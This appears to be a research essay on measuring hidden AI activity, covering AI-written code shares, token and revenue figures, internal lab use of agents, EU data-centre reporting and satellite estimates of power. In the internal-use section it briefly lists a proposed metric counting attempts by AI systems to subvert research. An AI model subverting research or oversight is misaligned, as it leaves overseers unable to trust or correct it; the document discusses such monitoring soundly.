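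Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the estimated effect came with accumulated use. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

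The share of work AI does differs greatly from the amount of work it adds. At a factor of 1.46, about a third of the pull requests would not have existed without AI. Yet AI had authored about nine in ten, so most of its pull requests replaced ones that people would have written. An outsider who inferred a tenfold increase in output from the 90% share would greatly overestimate the increase.

Spending would have been just as misleading. From July 2025 to April 2026, spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Spending per pull request therefore grew roughly twelvefold, and anyone who had assumed it was constant would have overestimated the growth in output by the same factor. Part of the increase came from more developers taking up Claude Code, which was new in July.

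Results from individual companies do little to narrow the range for all code. In the bounds example, suppose that companies responsible for a tenth of private activity all reported use of 90%. Without any assumption about the others, the range for overall use would shrink only from 4–84% to 11–83%. The company studied by He and colleagues is also unrepresentative, because its budgets and enthusiasm for AI were unusual. They suggest treating their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. Researchers would learn more about private code from a random sample of ten companies than from the detailed records of ten volunteers.

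Surveys reach many more companies, but they count developers who use AI instead of the code it writes. He and colleagues cite a 2026 Stack Overflow survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily. That figure would include a developer who asks a chatbot one question a day, even if no AI-written code reached a repository.

### What companies mean by "written by AI"

AI companies publish their own figures for private code. Google has put the share of its new code written by AI at 25%, then 50% and then 75%. When its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the first figure in October 2024, he described code that AI generated and engineers then reviewed and accepted. Coding agents were rare then, so much of that 25% was probably code completion, in which a model suggests the next few lines as a developer types. Completion leaves no markers in a repository, so a survey of markers would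 have missed it even in public code. The later rise may reflect both more AI-written code and a shift from completion to agents.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is a poor measure of how much the agents ran, because it leaves out drafts that staff threw away, which also took computation to produce.

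AI's share of code can also differ from its share of pull requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests changed about 56% more lines than others after the target was set. If AI wrote half of the pull requests at that ratio, it would account for 61% of the changed lines, and the company could accurately report either figure.

None of these figures measures how closely people supervised the work. An engineer may have planned a change in detail and corrected the agent at every step, or approved it without comment. He et al. found that the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Google and Anthropic also sell AI coding tools, so they have a commercial reason to prefer high figures. Their statements are good evidence that AI writes a great deal of their code, but can't replace figures from companies that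 publish nothing.

### Changes in the public sample

Steelwise's *The NCSC says brace for a patch wave*, a post on a British consultancy's blog, reports that NHS England ordered nearly all its public source code repositories to be made private by 11 May 2026. The reported reason was the rise of AI tools "capable of large-scale code ingestion". Teams could keep a repository public only with approval from an engineering board. Steelwise gives no count of the repositories affected, and a consultancy's blog is a weak source for an internal order. If the account is right, fear of AI led NHS England to make code private regardless of whether people or AI wrote it.

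Closures like this can distort an estimate even if nobody changes how they work. Imagine 20 units of public activity, 4 of which involve agents. If an organisation that accounts for 5 of the other 16 units closes its repositories, the public rate rises from 20% (4 of 20) to 27% (4 of 15). An analyst who missed the closure would report that agent use had grown by a third.

So far, the measured losses are small. Robbes and colleagues listed 130,621 projects in August 2025 and tried to analyse them in February 2026. The analysis failed for about 1,500 of them, or 1.1%. Most of these were no longer visible on GitHub, typically because their owners had made them private. The loss would matter more if agent use in the missing projects was unusually heavy or light.

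Developers can also withhold changes without making a repository private. A company that asks an agent to adapt an open-source library may find it easier to keep the altered copy than to send the changes back to the project. A count of repositories that have gone private would miss the agent's work, because the library itself would still be public.

New public projects also differ from older ones. Many are about AI agents, and one individual created more repositories with agent traces during the study period than Microsoft did. Among projects with agents, Java appears in 0.7% of the new ones but 3.1% of the older ones, while Rust's share has doubled to 10.5%. Few of the new projects resemble a business's large Java system, so their 72% adoption rate is a poor guide to agent use in that kind of private code.

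Following a fixed list of projects avoids part of this problem. Visible adoption rose from 22.2% to 26.5% between February and April 2026 in nearly the same set of older projects, so an influx of new ones cannot explain the rise. This is good evidence that agent use was spreading in established public code, though some of the rise could come from developers leaving more markers. We cannot tell from a list of public projects whether private use grew at the same pace.

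## What usage reports reveal

Usage reports cover some of the activity that a survey of public repositories misses, because they count tokens processed for private code as well as public code. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that.

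Estimating hidden activity from a token count like this depends on four premises. The count has to cover the activity in question, and a token has to mean the same thing from one report to the next. The company has to report consistently rather than pick whichever number looks best. If the aim is to estimate work as well as computation, more tokens also have to mean more work.

### The figures companies publish

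Some token counts cover everything a company's models process, while others cover only its API (application programming interface), through which other software sends requests to a model. Companies also publish their revenue, how many users and large customers they have, and samples of what people use AI for.

| Figure | Recent example | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Google: over 3.2 quadrillion a month (May 2026) | Tokens processed "across our surfaces" | Google's models running on other people's hardware |
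| API tokens | Google: nearly 32 billion a minute (October 2026) | Requests from software to Google's own models | Use that doesn't pass through the API |
| Large customers | Microsoft: over 250 expected to pass 1 trillion tokens a year | Customers above a threshold | Smaller customers, and how far the large ones exceed the threshold |
| Users | OpenAI: 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | People active at least once in the week | How much each person did |
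| Annualised revenue | Anthropic: over $65 billion (end of July 2026) | Recent revenue, scaled up to a full year | Free use and the company's own use |
| Conversation samples | Anthropic's Economic Index (March 2026) | The kinds of task in a sample of conversations | The total volume of use |

Nobody outside the companies is publicly known to check the figures for tokens, users, customers or conversations. Auditors examine a company's yearly accounts, but these don't include annualised revenue. Anthropic's figure is even less reliable because it comes from an August 2026 Reuters report that cited a source, not from a company statement.

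### What the counts cover

Google's monthly token total is far too broad to measure how much coding agents do in private repositories. In May, Pichai put API traffic at roughly 19 billion tokens a minute. That comes to 0.82 quadrillion over a 30-day month (19 billion × 43,200 minutes), about a quarter of the total. The rest presumably came mainly from Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini chatbot app.

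Even the API quarter includes much besides code, such as customer-service bots and translation. It may also omit some coding, because Pichai did not say which count includes Antigravity, Google's own platform for coding agents. The API figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the work of coding agents.

Some of the tokens come from features that run without a user asking for them. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May, many of whom only wanted to search. Google's advertising business also uses its models, which produced more than 1.5 billion pieces of advertising material in the third quarter of 2026, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. This computation belongs in an estimate of electricity use, but an analyst estimating how often people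 turn to AI for help should subtract it as background. Google doesn't publish how much of it there is.

A provider's count also leaves out the use of models that run on people's own devices. Google, for example, gives away a family of small models called Gemma that people can run themselves. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported over 900 million downloads. Some people never run the model they download and others run it all day, so the number of downloads is a poor guide to how many tokens go uncounted.

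Adding companies' figures together can instead overstate usage, because a model's maker and the cloud company that hosts it may both count the same tokens. If the maker reports 8 quadrillion tokens and the host reports 10 quadrillion, but 3 quadrillion appear in both reports, the sum is 18 quadrillion and the true total is 15 quadrillion. Google's API figure avoids some of this overlap because it covers only Google's own models. Pichai set no such limit when he reported that over 375 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year.

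Reported revenue can overlap too. Suppose a customer pays the host $100 and the host passes $80 to the maker. Depending on their accounting, the maker may report $100 or $80, and the host may report $100 or $20. Together they report between $100 and $200 for a single purchase.

### What a token stands for

Google's monthly total is about 400,000 tokens per person on Earth, or around 300,000 English words. People clearly do not write or read that much text with Google's models, so most of the tokens must be text that only machines handle, or something other than text.

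Reasoning is one source of unseen tokens. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user normally sees only a summary of these steps or nothing at all. A model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer produces 3,300 tokens in total. If an update doubles the length of its reasoning, the same question produces 6,300 tokens, and the provider's count rises by 91% without any increase in the number of questions.

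Coding agents add far more tokens by re-reading. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent must send it the whole history of the task at every step. If a task starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds another 2,000, the history is 120,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has taken in 3.45 million, about 29 times as much. A task of 100 steps would take 11.9 million, more than three times as many tokens for twice as many steps. A shift towards longer tasks can therefore raise the token count much faster than the number of steps.

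Providers usually cache the results of processing the earlier text so the model can reuse them, which means a cached token takes much less computing than a new one. A company could reasonably count cached tokens in full or leave them out, and in the 50-step example this choice could change the reported input by a factor of almost 30. Pichai did not say how Google counts them.

Models also convert images, sound and video into tokens. In May 2026 Google launched Omni, a model that generates video, and by July the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day had risen by 40%. If video makes up a growing share of tokens, comparing token counts with those from 2024 partly compares video with text. A new model can also split the same sentence into more or fewer tokens than its predecessor.

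The amount of computation needed per token also varies by model. A small model may need only a small fraction of what a large one does. An analyst who estimates chip or electricity use from token counts therefore needs to know which models produced the tokens, and companies rarely publish that.

### Changing definitions and chosen numbers

Google has updated its figure for API tokens every quarter, which makes it one of the better series available. In October 2025, Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute "via direct API use by our customers". The investor Tunguz quotes almost the same wording from the next set of results, and it appears again in Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). In May and July, Pichai spoke only of "our model APIs".

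| Occasion | Tokens a minute | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | Direct API use by customers |
| Results for the fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 10 billion | Direct API use by customers |
| Results for the first quarter of 2026 | Over 16 billion | Direct API use by customers |
| I/O conference, May 2026 | About 19 billion | "Our model APIs" |
| Results for the second quarter of 2026 | About 22 billion | "Our model APIs" |
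| Results for the third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 32 billion | APIs for Google's own models |

The change in wording could matter if Google's own staff use the same APIs. In May, Google's internal developer tools processed more than 3 trillion tokens a day, or about 2 billion a minute. If May's figure of 19 billion tokens a minute included these and the previous figure of 16 billion did not, customer use had grown only to 17 billion, and two-thirds of the apparent increase came from the new definition. However, Pichai compared July's 22 billion directly with the earlier 16 billion, which suggests that Google regards them as the same measure. Google may have changed the wording only to shorten the sentence.

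Rounding adds a smaller error. A rise from 22 to 32 billion is 45%, but *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives the growth as 40%. Rounding could explain the gap, since true values of 22.4 and 31.5 billion would round to the same figures but give growth of 41%. On any of these readings, API traffic more than quadrupled in a year, and neither rounding nor internal use at May's scale could explain most of that increase.

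A company can also mislead without changing a definition, by choosing which number to publish. In July, Pichai updated the API figure but gave no new monthly total. Nothing suggests that the total was disappointing, but a company with several counts can report whichever is growing fastest each time. Every figure will be true, but an analyst who treats them as a single series will overestimate growth.

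User counts are especially easy to misread because companies use different periods. OpenAI counts people active in a week, while Google has usually counted people active in a month. Pichai reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app in July. Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) gives no period for the one billion users he announced in October, though Rijo treats the figure as monthly. OpenAI leads whether Google's figure is weekly or monthly, because anyone active in a given week is also active in that month, so OpenAI's monthly count must be at least its weekly count of 1.2 billion. If its weekly count had been 800 million, the figures would not show which company had more monthly users.

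The choice of products can affect a usage figure more than the choice of period. CIO Dive reported that in October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI features across the company's products had about 900 million monthly users and its Copilot assistants had 150 million. The first figure is six times the second. Both are accurate for what they count, but the first includes people who encounter an AI feature in a product they already used for something else.

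AI activity can grow much faster than the number of users. In the year to May 2026, the Gemini app's monthly users rose from 400 million to over 900 million, a factor of about 2.3, while daily requests grew more than sevenfold. Requests per user therefore roughly tripled. An estimate of activity based only on the number of users would have missed that increase.

People also introduce errors when they repeat reported figures. Tunguz compares Microsoft's 250 customers above 1 trillion tokens a year with nearly 350 Google customers above 100 billion, and infers from the tenfold gap that Microsoft's largest customers probably use much more. But he gives no period for the Google figure. If it covers a single month, Google's threshold is equivalent to 1.2 trillion tokens a year, close to Microsoft's. The monthly reading is more plausible, because by May over 375 of Google's customers had each passed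 a trillion within 12 months. Tunguz also describes Google's 10 billion tokens a minute as an annualised rate of over 430 trillion, but that is the monthly total. The yearly total is about 5.3 quadrillion.

### From revenue to tokens

When a company publishes no token count, an analyst can try to estimate one from its revenue. At Anthropic's reported $65 billion a year and an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, customers would be buying 13 quadrillion tokens a year. At $2 per million, the same revenue would mean 32.5 quadrillion.

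The result is a rate at one moment, not a total for the past year. Companies calculate annualised revenue by scaling up a recent month or quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in $127.58 billion from July to September 2026, and Pichai called this a half-trillion-dollar run rate because four such quarters would make $510 billion. A fast-growing company's annualised revenue can be much higher than its revenue over the past year. If monthly revenue had quadrupled over the year at a constant growth rate, the company would have received only about 54% of the annualised figure.

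Neither $5 nor $2 is a published average, but a sales claim by Pichai allows a rough check of the $5 figure. He said that top companies process about a trillion tokens a day, and that moving 80% of this work from other leading models to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash would save them over $1 billion a year. Eighty per cent of a year's tokens is 292 trillion, so the saving is about $3.40 per million. He also said that Flash costs less than half as much as comparable models, which would put their average price between about $3.40 and $6.80 per million tokens. The assumed $5 falls within this range, but Pichai was promoting Flash and had reason to compare it with expensive models.

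Google probably charged less than $5 per million tokens on average. Its cloud business took in just over $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while API traffic rose from 10 to 16 billion tokens a minute. At an average of 13 billion a minute, the API processed about 1.7 quadrillion tokens in the quarter. At $5 per million, the API alone would have brought in $8.4 billion, or about 40% of cloud revenue. That seems too much for a business that also sells storage, office software and ordinary computing. A price that is right for one company may therefore be wrong for another by a factor of two or more.

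Even within a single price list, the average price per token depends on the mix of tokens. Suppose a provider charges $3 per million tokens for new input, $0.30 for input from the cache and $15 for output. A million tokens would cost $0.81 ($0.27 + $0.24 + $0.30) for an agent that uses 900,000 cached tokens, 80,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, and $9 for a chat service that uses equal amounts of new input and output. If all of the $65 billion came from such agents, it would correspond to 80 quadrillion tokens a year; if it all came from such chats, 7.2 quadrillion.

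Subscriptions widen the range further because subscribers pay the same however much they use. Someone who pays $20 a month and uses 100,000 tokens pays $200 per million, while someone who uses 50 million pays $0.40 per million. A provider knows the average across its subscribers, but outsiders usually have to guess it.

If subscriptions bring in 40% of the $65 billion, and subscribers pay an average of between $0.50 and $20 per million tokens, they would be using between 1.3 and 52 quadrillion tokens a year. The other $39 billion, at $2 to $5 per million tokens, would add between 7.8 and 19.5 quadrillion. The total would be between 9.1 and 71.5 quadrillion, a range of nearly a factor of 8, compared with a factor of 2.5 without subscriptions. At the low end, Anthropic would be processing less than a quarter as many tokens as Google did at its May rate of 38 quadrillion a year, and at the high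 end nearly twice as many, so on these assumptions it is impossible to tell from revenue which company processes more.

Paid subscription counts are a weak measure of AI use. Google had 350 million paid subscriptions in early 2026, but it named YouTube and Google One, which sells online storage, as the main drivers. The counts also omit free users, who use tokens without paying.

As with other signals, growth in revenue is a better guide to token use than the level of revenue only if the conversion factor stays the same. Here that factor depends on the average price per token. If revenue triples while the price halves, token use has risen sixfold.

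### Tokens and work

At the company He and colleagues studied, token spending per pull request rose twelvefold, which suggests that even a perfect token count would be a poor measure of completed work. The extra spending may have gone to harder tasks, better checking or waste, and the totals don't show which.

SemiAnalysis describes another way token use can grow faster than the work people used to pay for. If the price of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, people will order one before every project. Each review may be worth something, but few buyers would have paid $2,000 for it. Valuing the new reviews at the old price would greatly exaggerate how much AI had added, although ignoring them would leave out some benefit.

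Samples of conversations could help show what the tokens are used for. SemiAnalysis cites the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index as showing that 37% of tokens go to computing and mathematics. However, the Index samples conversations, and a topic's share of conversations can be very different from its share of tokens. If 37% of conversations were about computing and each used ten times as many tokens as the others, computing would account for 85% of the tokens. A sample also cannot show whether the advice was any good.

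SemiAnalysis compares this heavy use with software investment's contribution to American GDP, which has not risen above its earlier trend. It interprets the contrast as an early sign of valuable output that the statistics miss. But many of the tokens may instead have produced little of value. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on finished software and how much people use it, rather than more token data.

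Supply can limit token counts too. Pichai told investors in July that Google remained "supply constrained", meaning customers wanted more than it could provide. In that situation, the count depends on how many chips are available and how efficient the models are. It could jump when a new data centre opens, even if demand has not changed, or stay flat while unmet demand grows.

### Use inside the laboratories

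AI companies also use their models on their own work. This use brings in no revenue and adds no customers, so neither figure can reveal it. It may also run on models the company hasn't released.

Google has published one direct measure, the number of tokens its internal developer tools process. According to Pichai, they processed half a trillion a day in March 2026 and more than 3 trillion a day by 19 May. The volume doubled every 19 to 31 days, depending on when in March the first reading was taken. The May rate is about 90 trillion tokens a month, or 3% of Google's overall total if that total includes internal use. It is equal to about 11% of API traffic and three times the trillion tokens a day that Pichai gave for top companies.

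It is hard to estimate how much work those tokens represent. In July, Pichai said a team on Google's Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year project in three months with the help of Google's models. Companies tend to tell investors about their best cases, so the average gain could be much smaller, and there is no published figure for how many tokens the team used.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. Bollinger and colleagues put a highly active agent at 5 million output tokens and about $75 a day. If all 30,000 worked at that pace around the clock, they would produce roughly 150 billion output tokens a day, which would cost a customer about $2.25 million a day, or $0.8 billion a year.

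The $75 works out at $15 per million output tokens, so it probably leaves out the text that agents read. If output makes up 37% of an agent's bill, as in the price example above, the yearly cost would be about $2.2 billion, or 3.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. The cost could be lower if 30,000 was a peak or if many agents were waiting for a program to finish. It could be much higher if Anthropic has several such platforms or if its agents use more expensive models. The calculation also leaves out training, during which models generate large amounts of text that nobody orders.

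Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads this work under human supervision, so the measure is stricter than the share of code that AI writes, which was already over 80% in May. The figure measures work, though most outsiders would prefer a figure for computation.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they might give too much credit to AI or misjudge who made the important decisions when the record is incomplete. If a newer model did the later ratings, the change of model could explain some of the rise. Such errors would have to be very large to produce the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, so Claude's role almost certainly grew. The exact level is much less certain until people outside the company have rated a sample of the same work.

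Anthropic's two figures cannot be converted into each other, because one agent could lead an important project using relatively few tokens, while thousands of agents could run routine tests without leading any projects. The 26% therefore does not mean that Claude uses 26% of the research computing.

### Metrics for internal use

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that would give a fuller picture. Some come from experiments, such as tests of how well AI performs research tasks with and without people. Others come from staff surveys or software that tracks how researchers spend their time. The rest include defects found in AI-generated work, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the number of researchers, and lists of what AI systems may do without approval. The distribution of computing and the capital share of research spending are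 the two metrics most directly relevant to dark compute.

A company reporting its distribution of computing would say how much it uses for each stage of training, for evaluation and experiments, for internal inference and for customers. Inference means running a finished model, so internal inference includes the company's own coding and research agents. Chan and colleagues argue for comparing internal inference with the computing that serves customers, because internal use can rise simply from the growth of the whole company.

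Suppose a company's internal inference doubles from 10 units to 20. If inference for customers also doubles, from 100 to 200, the ratio of internal to customer inference stays at 10%, and the increase may be ordinary growth. If inference for customers grows only to 125, the ratio rises to 16%, which suggests that the company is handing more of its own work to AI.

The ratio can still mislead. A price cut that tripled customer use would lower it even if internal automation was advancing quickly, and losing a large customer would raise it with no change inside the company. Chan and colleagues note that market conditions and efficiency gains both affect the split. Companies might also define the categories differently. When one model grades another's answers during training, for instance, one company might count that as training and another as internal inference. Reporting the absolute amounts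 alongside the ratio would reveal the effect of a price cut or a lost customer, but only shared definitions would make the categories consistent across companies.

The capital share is the cost of computing for research and development divided by all research and development spending, including salaries. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If AI takes over work from people, the share should rise. But it would also rise, to 83%, if the company spent another $4 billion on a larger training run and automated nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of computing, which would show whether the extra money went to training or inference.

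Companies could produce both figures fairly easily, because they already track computing closely to control costs and record research spending for tax purposes. The main obstacle is commercial secrecy, since a breakdown of a company's computing use would show competitors how large its resources are and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing even the amount of computing used for the first stage of training. Outsiders can roughly estimate how spending is split between research and customers, but not in enough detail to isolate internal agents.

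Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. Such totals would protect individual companies but could hide a sharp change at one of them. If five companies of equal size each had a ratio of 10% and one of them jumped to 40%, the industry figure would rise only to 16%. Governments would also need some way to check the reports. A company that feared intervention might understate how far it had automated its research, while one seeking investors might overstate it. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of the data with standard methods.

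## From power figures to numbers of chips

AI companies can keep their token counts secret, but their chips need electricity, and large power supplies are hard to hide. An analyst can estimate the number of chips from a power figure by subtracting the power used for cooling and other purposes, then dividing the rest by the power needed per chip. This works only if the figure covers the chips in question, the analyst knows what else it covers, and the assumed watts per chip are right for the chips installed.

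| Source | What the figure covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts stated by an AI company | The capacity the company uses, including rented capacity | Which chips it has, and often whether cooling is included |
| Electricity total in a company's environmental report | The company's operations over a year | How much went to AI |
| National and world estimates | All data centres in an area | The share of any one company, and usually of AI |
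| Utility and permit filings | The planned maximum at one site | What is installed and running |
| Satellite images | Cooling units, generators and substations at one site | The chips inside and who uses them |

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Some of these sources give power, in gigawatts, and others give energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt drawn for a year is 8.76 TWh. OpenAI has stated a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which would amount to 16.6 TWh a year at full power. But data centres rarely draw their full capacity. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maps large AI data centres, puts their average draw at 60 to 80% of capacity, which would bring OpenAI's use down to between 10 and 13.3 TWh a year.

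The same gap can also lead to an undercount. A site that used 10 TWh in a year drew 1.14 gigawatts on average, and an analyst who took that average for the site's capacity would miss a fifth to two-fifths of the equipment.

National and world totals for data centre electricity use cover far more than AI. Data centres in the EU used about 68 TWh in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that data centres use 4 to 5% of US electricity. Both figures include web hosting, storage and office software.

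Published world totals for 2025 also differ, with one at about 448 TWh and another at about 485. Several ordinary choices could explain this 8% gap. One estimate may include small server rooms or cryptocurrency mines that the other leaves out. Even with identical server figures, using an average PUE of 1.40 in one estimate and 1.52 in the other would produce a gap of about this size. A forecast made during the year can also differ from an estimate made afterwards. The totals alone are not enough to tell which of these is responsible. The 37 TWh gap is small next to the world total, but it is more than twice what OpenAI's stated capacity could use in a year, so an analyst cannot find one AI company by subtracting everything else from a world total.

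Utility and permit filings cover individual sites, but they mostly describe plans. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that operators often size these generators to carry the site's peak load, so their total capacity is a useful clue to that load. However, the largest AI sites increasingly have backup capacity far below their peak load. Plans can also stall, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025.

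### Why a company total cannot isolate AI

Suppose a technology company reports that it used 30 TWh last year, and the figure is exact. If AI chips and their cooling took between 30% and 60% of it, AI used 9 to 18 TWh. If the company's AI laboratory used between a third and two-thirds of that, the laboratory used 3 to 12 TWh. The laboratory's highest possible use is four times its lowest, even though the reported figure contains no error.

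These shares are uncertain because companies seldom publish them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) collects what is known about the two technology companies with the largest in-house laboratories. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing served its cloud business in 2025, but it is unclear whether she meant half of the power, money or chips. Some of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Meta uses many of its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users, and Epoch AI puts the share used by Meta's AI laboratory at 33 to 80%, an estimate it calls "pretty rough".

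Growth in the company's total electricity use is not a much better guide to how much AI uses, because ordinary computing can change too. Suppose the total rose from 24 to 30 TWh. If more efficient servers had cut the electricity used for ordinary computing by 2 TWh, AI use would have grown by 8 TWh, but if ordinary computing had grown by 3 TWh, AI use would have grown by only 3 TWh.

OpenAI and Anthropic pose a different problem, because their cloud partners own virtually all the chips they use. OpenAI's electricity use is spread across Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, and mixed with that of their other customers. No single cloud company's environmental report could therefore give OpenAI's total, even if it separated AI from everything else.

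### Europe's confidential database

The EU already collects much of what an analyst would want. Any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand must report its energy use and other indicators to an EU database, directly or through a national scheme. Four full racks of Nvidia's GB300 system would exceed that threshold. The first reports were due in September 2024, and operators have had to file every May since, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026). The European Commission publishes only the totals for each member state and for the EU, on a public dashboard.

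Article 5 of the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, traced the clause to industry lobbying. A draft from December 2023 provided for publication "in aggregated form". In early 2024, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed the same new article, which made all site-level data confidential and exempted it from freedom-of-information requests. The final text, published that March, contained the article almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could break EU transparency rules, including the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

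AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026) reported that the Commission rejected the accusation of verbatim copying. The Commission also told Investigate Europe that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The documents partly support this, since the first draft already limited publication to aggregates. But the stronger restriction, which forbids officials to release figures on request, arrived with the lobbyists' article.

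Another reason, according to people close to the Commission, is that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. But only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had filed by the time of the investigation, which implies roughly 2,100 eligible sites. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. Ireland, where data centres are a large part of electricity demand, missed the first two rounds of reporting, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. Even officials with access to the whole database therefore have a very incomplete picture, and the published totals have the same gaps.

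In May 2026, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. The Commission chose a narrower change. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), published in September, would give each site a public label from August 2027. The label would show a few indicators, including PUE, graded from A to G. A PUE of 1.15 or less would earn an A, and one above 1.9 a G, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). A site's total electricity use would stay confidential. Members of Parliament objected to this in committee on 10 November, while the regulation was still under scrutiny, the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling reported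 in *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*.

The labels would still help an analyst estimate how much power a site's computing equipment draws, but only if the analyst had the site's total power from another source. If a permit put that total at 100 megawatts, a PUE of 1.15 would leave about 87 megawatts for computing equipment, and a PUE of 1.9 would leave about 53. The same regulation moves the point at which operators measure IT energy closer to the equipment. Electrical losses before that point would no longer count as IT energy, so a site's PUE could rise without any change in how it runs.

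### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Satellite images avoid the problem of secrecy because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses leaves it as heat. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands around the building or on its roof. Epoch AI looks for this equipment, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, since a large building without them is probably a warehouse or factory.

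The next step is to identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features visible in an image. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

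total site power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity rather than the average. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their combined cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts according to the model. With an illustrative overhead of 1.1, the building would have about 191 megawatts of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.2 would bring its total power to about 230 megawatts. The cooling figure can be checked against a permit document, which lists a nominal water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or 212 megawatts using standard conversions.

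Few sites allow such a check. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors seem smaller in practice. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, the largest error was originally greater, and Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement at new sites would be.

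Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, the factor rises to about 1.5 for 90% of estimates. The accuracy of a total over many sites depends on whether the errors are shared. Independent errors at 99 sites of equal size would largely cancel, and the total would be accurate to within about 5%. But if the model misjudged a common type of chiller, the error would recur at every site with that chiller, and adding more sites would not remove it.

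Misidentifying the cooling equipment can distort an estimate more than misjudging its capacity. When Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The method also fails at standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Water-cooled chillers are often indoors, and the small fans on air-cooled ones are distinct only in images with pixels smaller than 30 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

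The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they draw. The federation's report says that no image can show the chips, but that images can still support broad estimates of capacity and independent checks on company claims. In its two case studies, a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the images did not always match what companies had announced.

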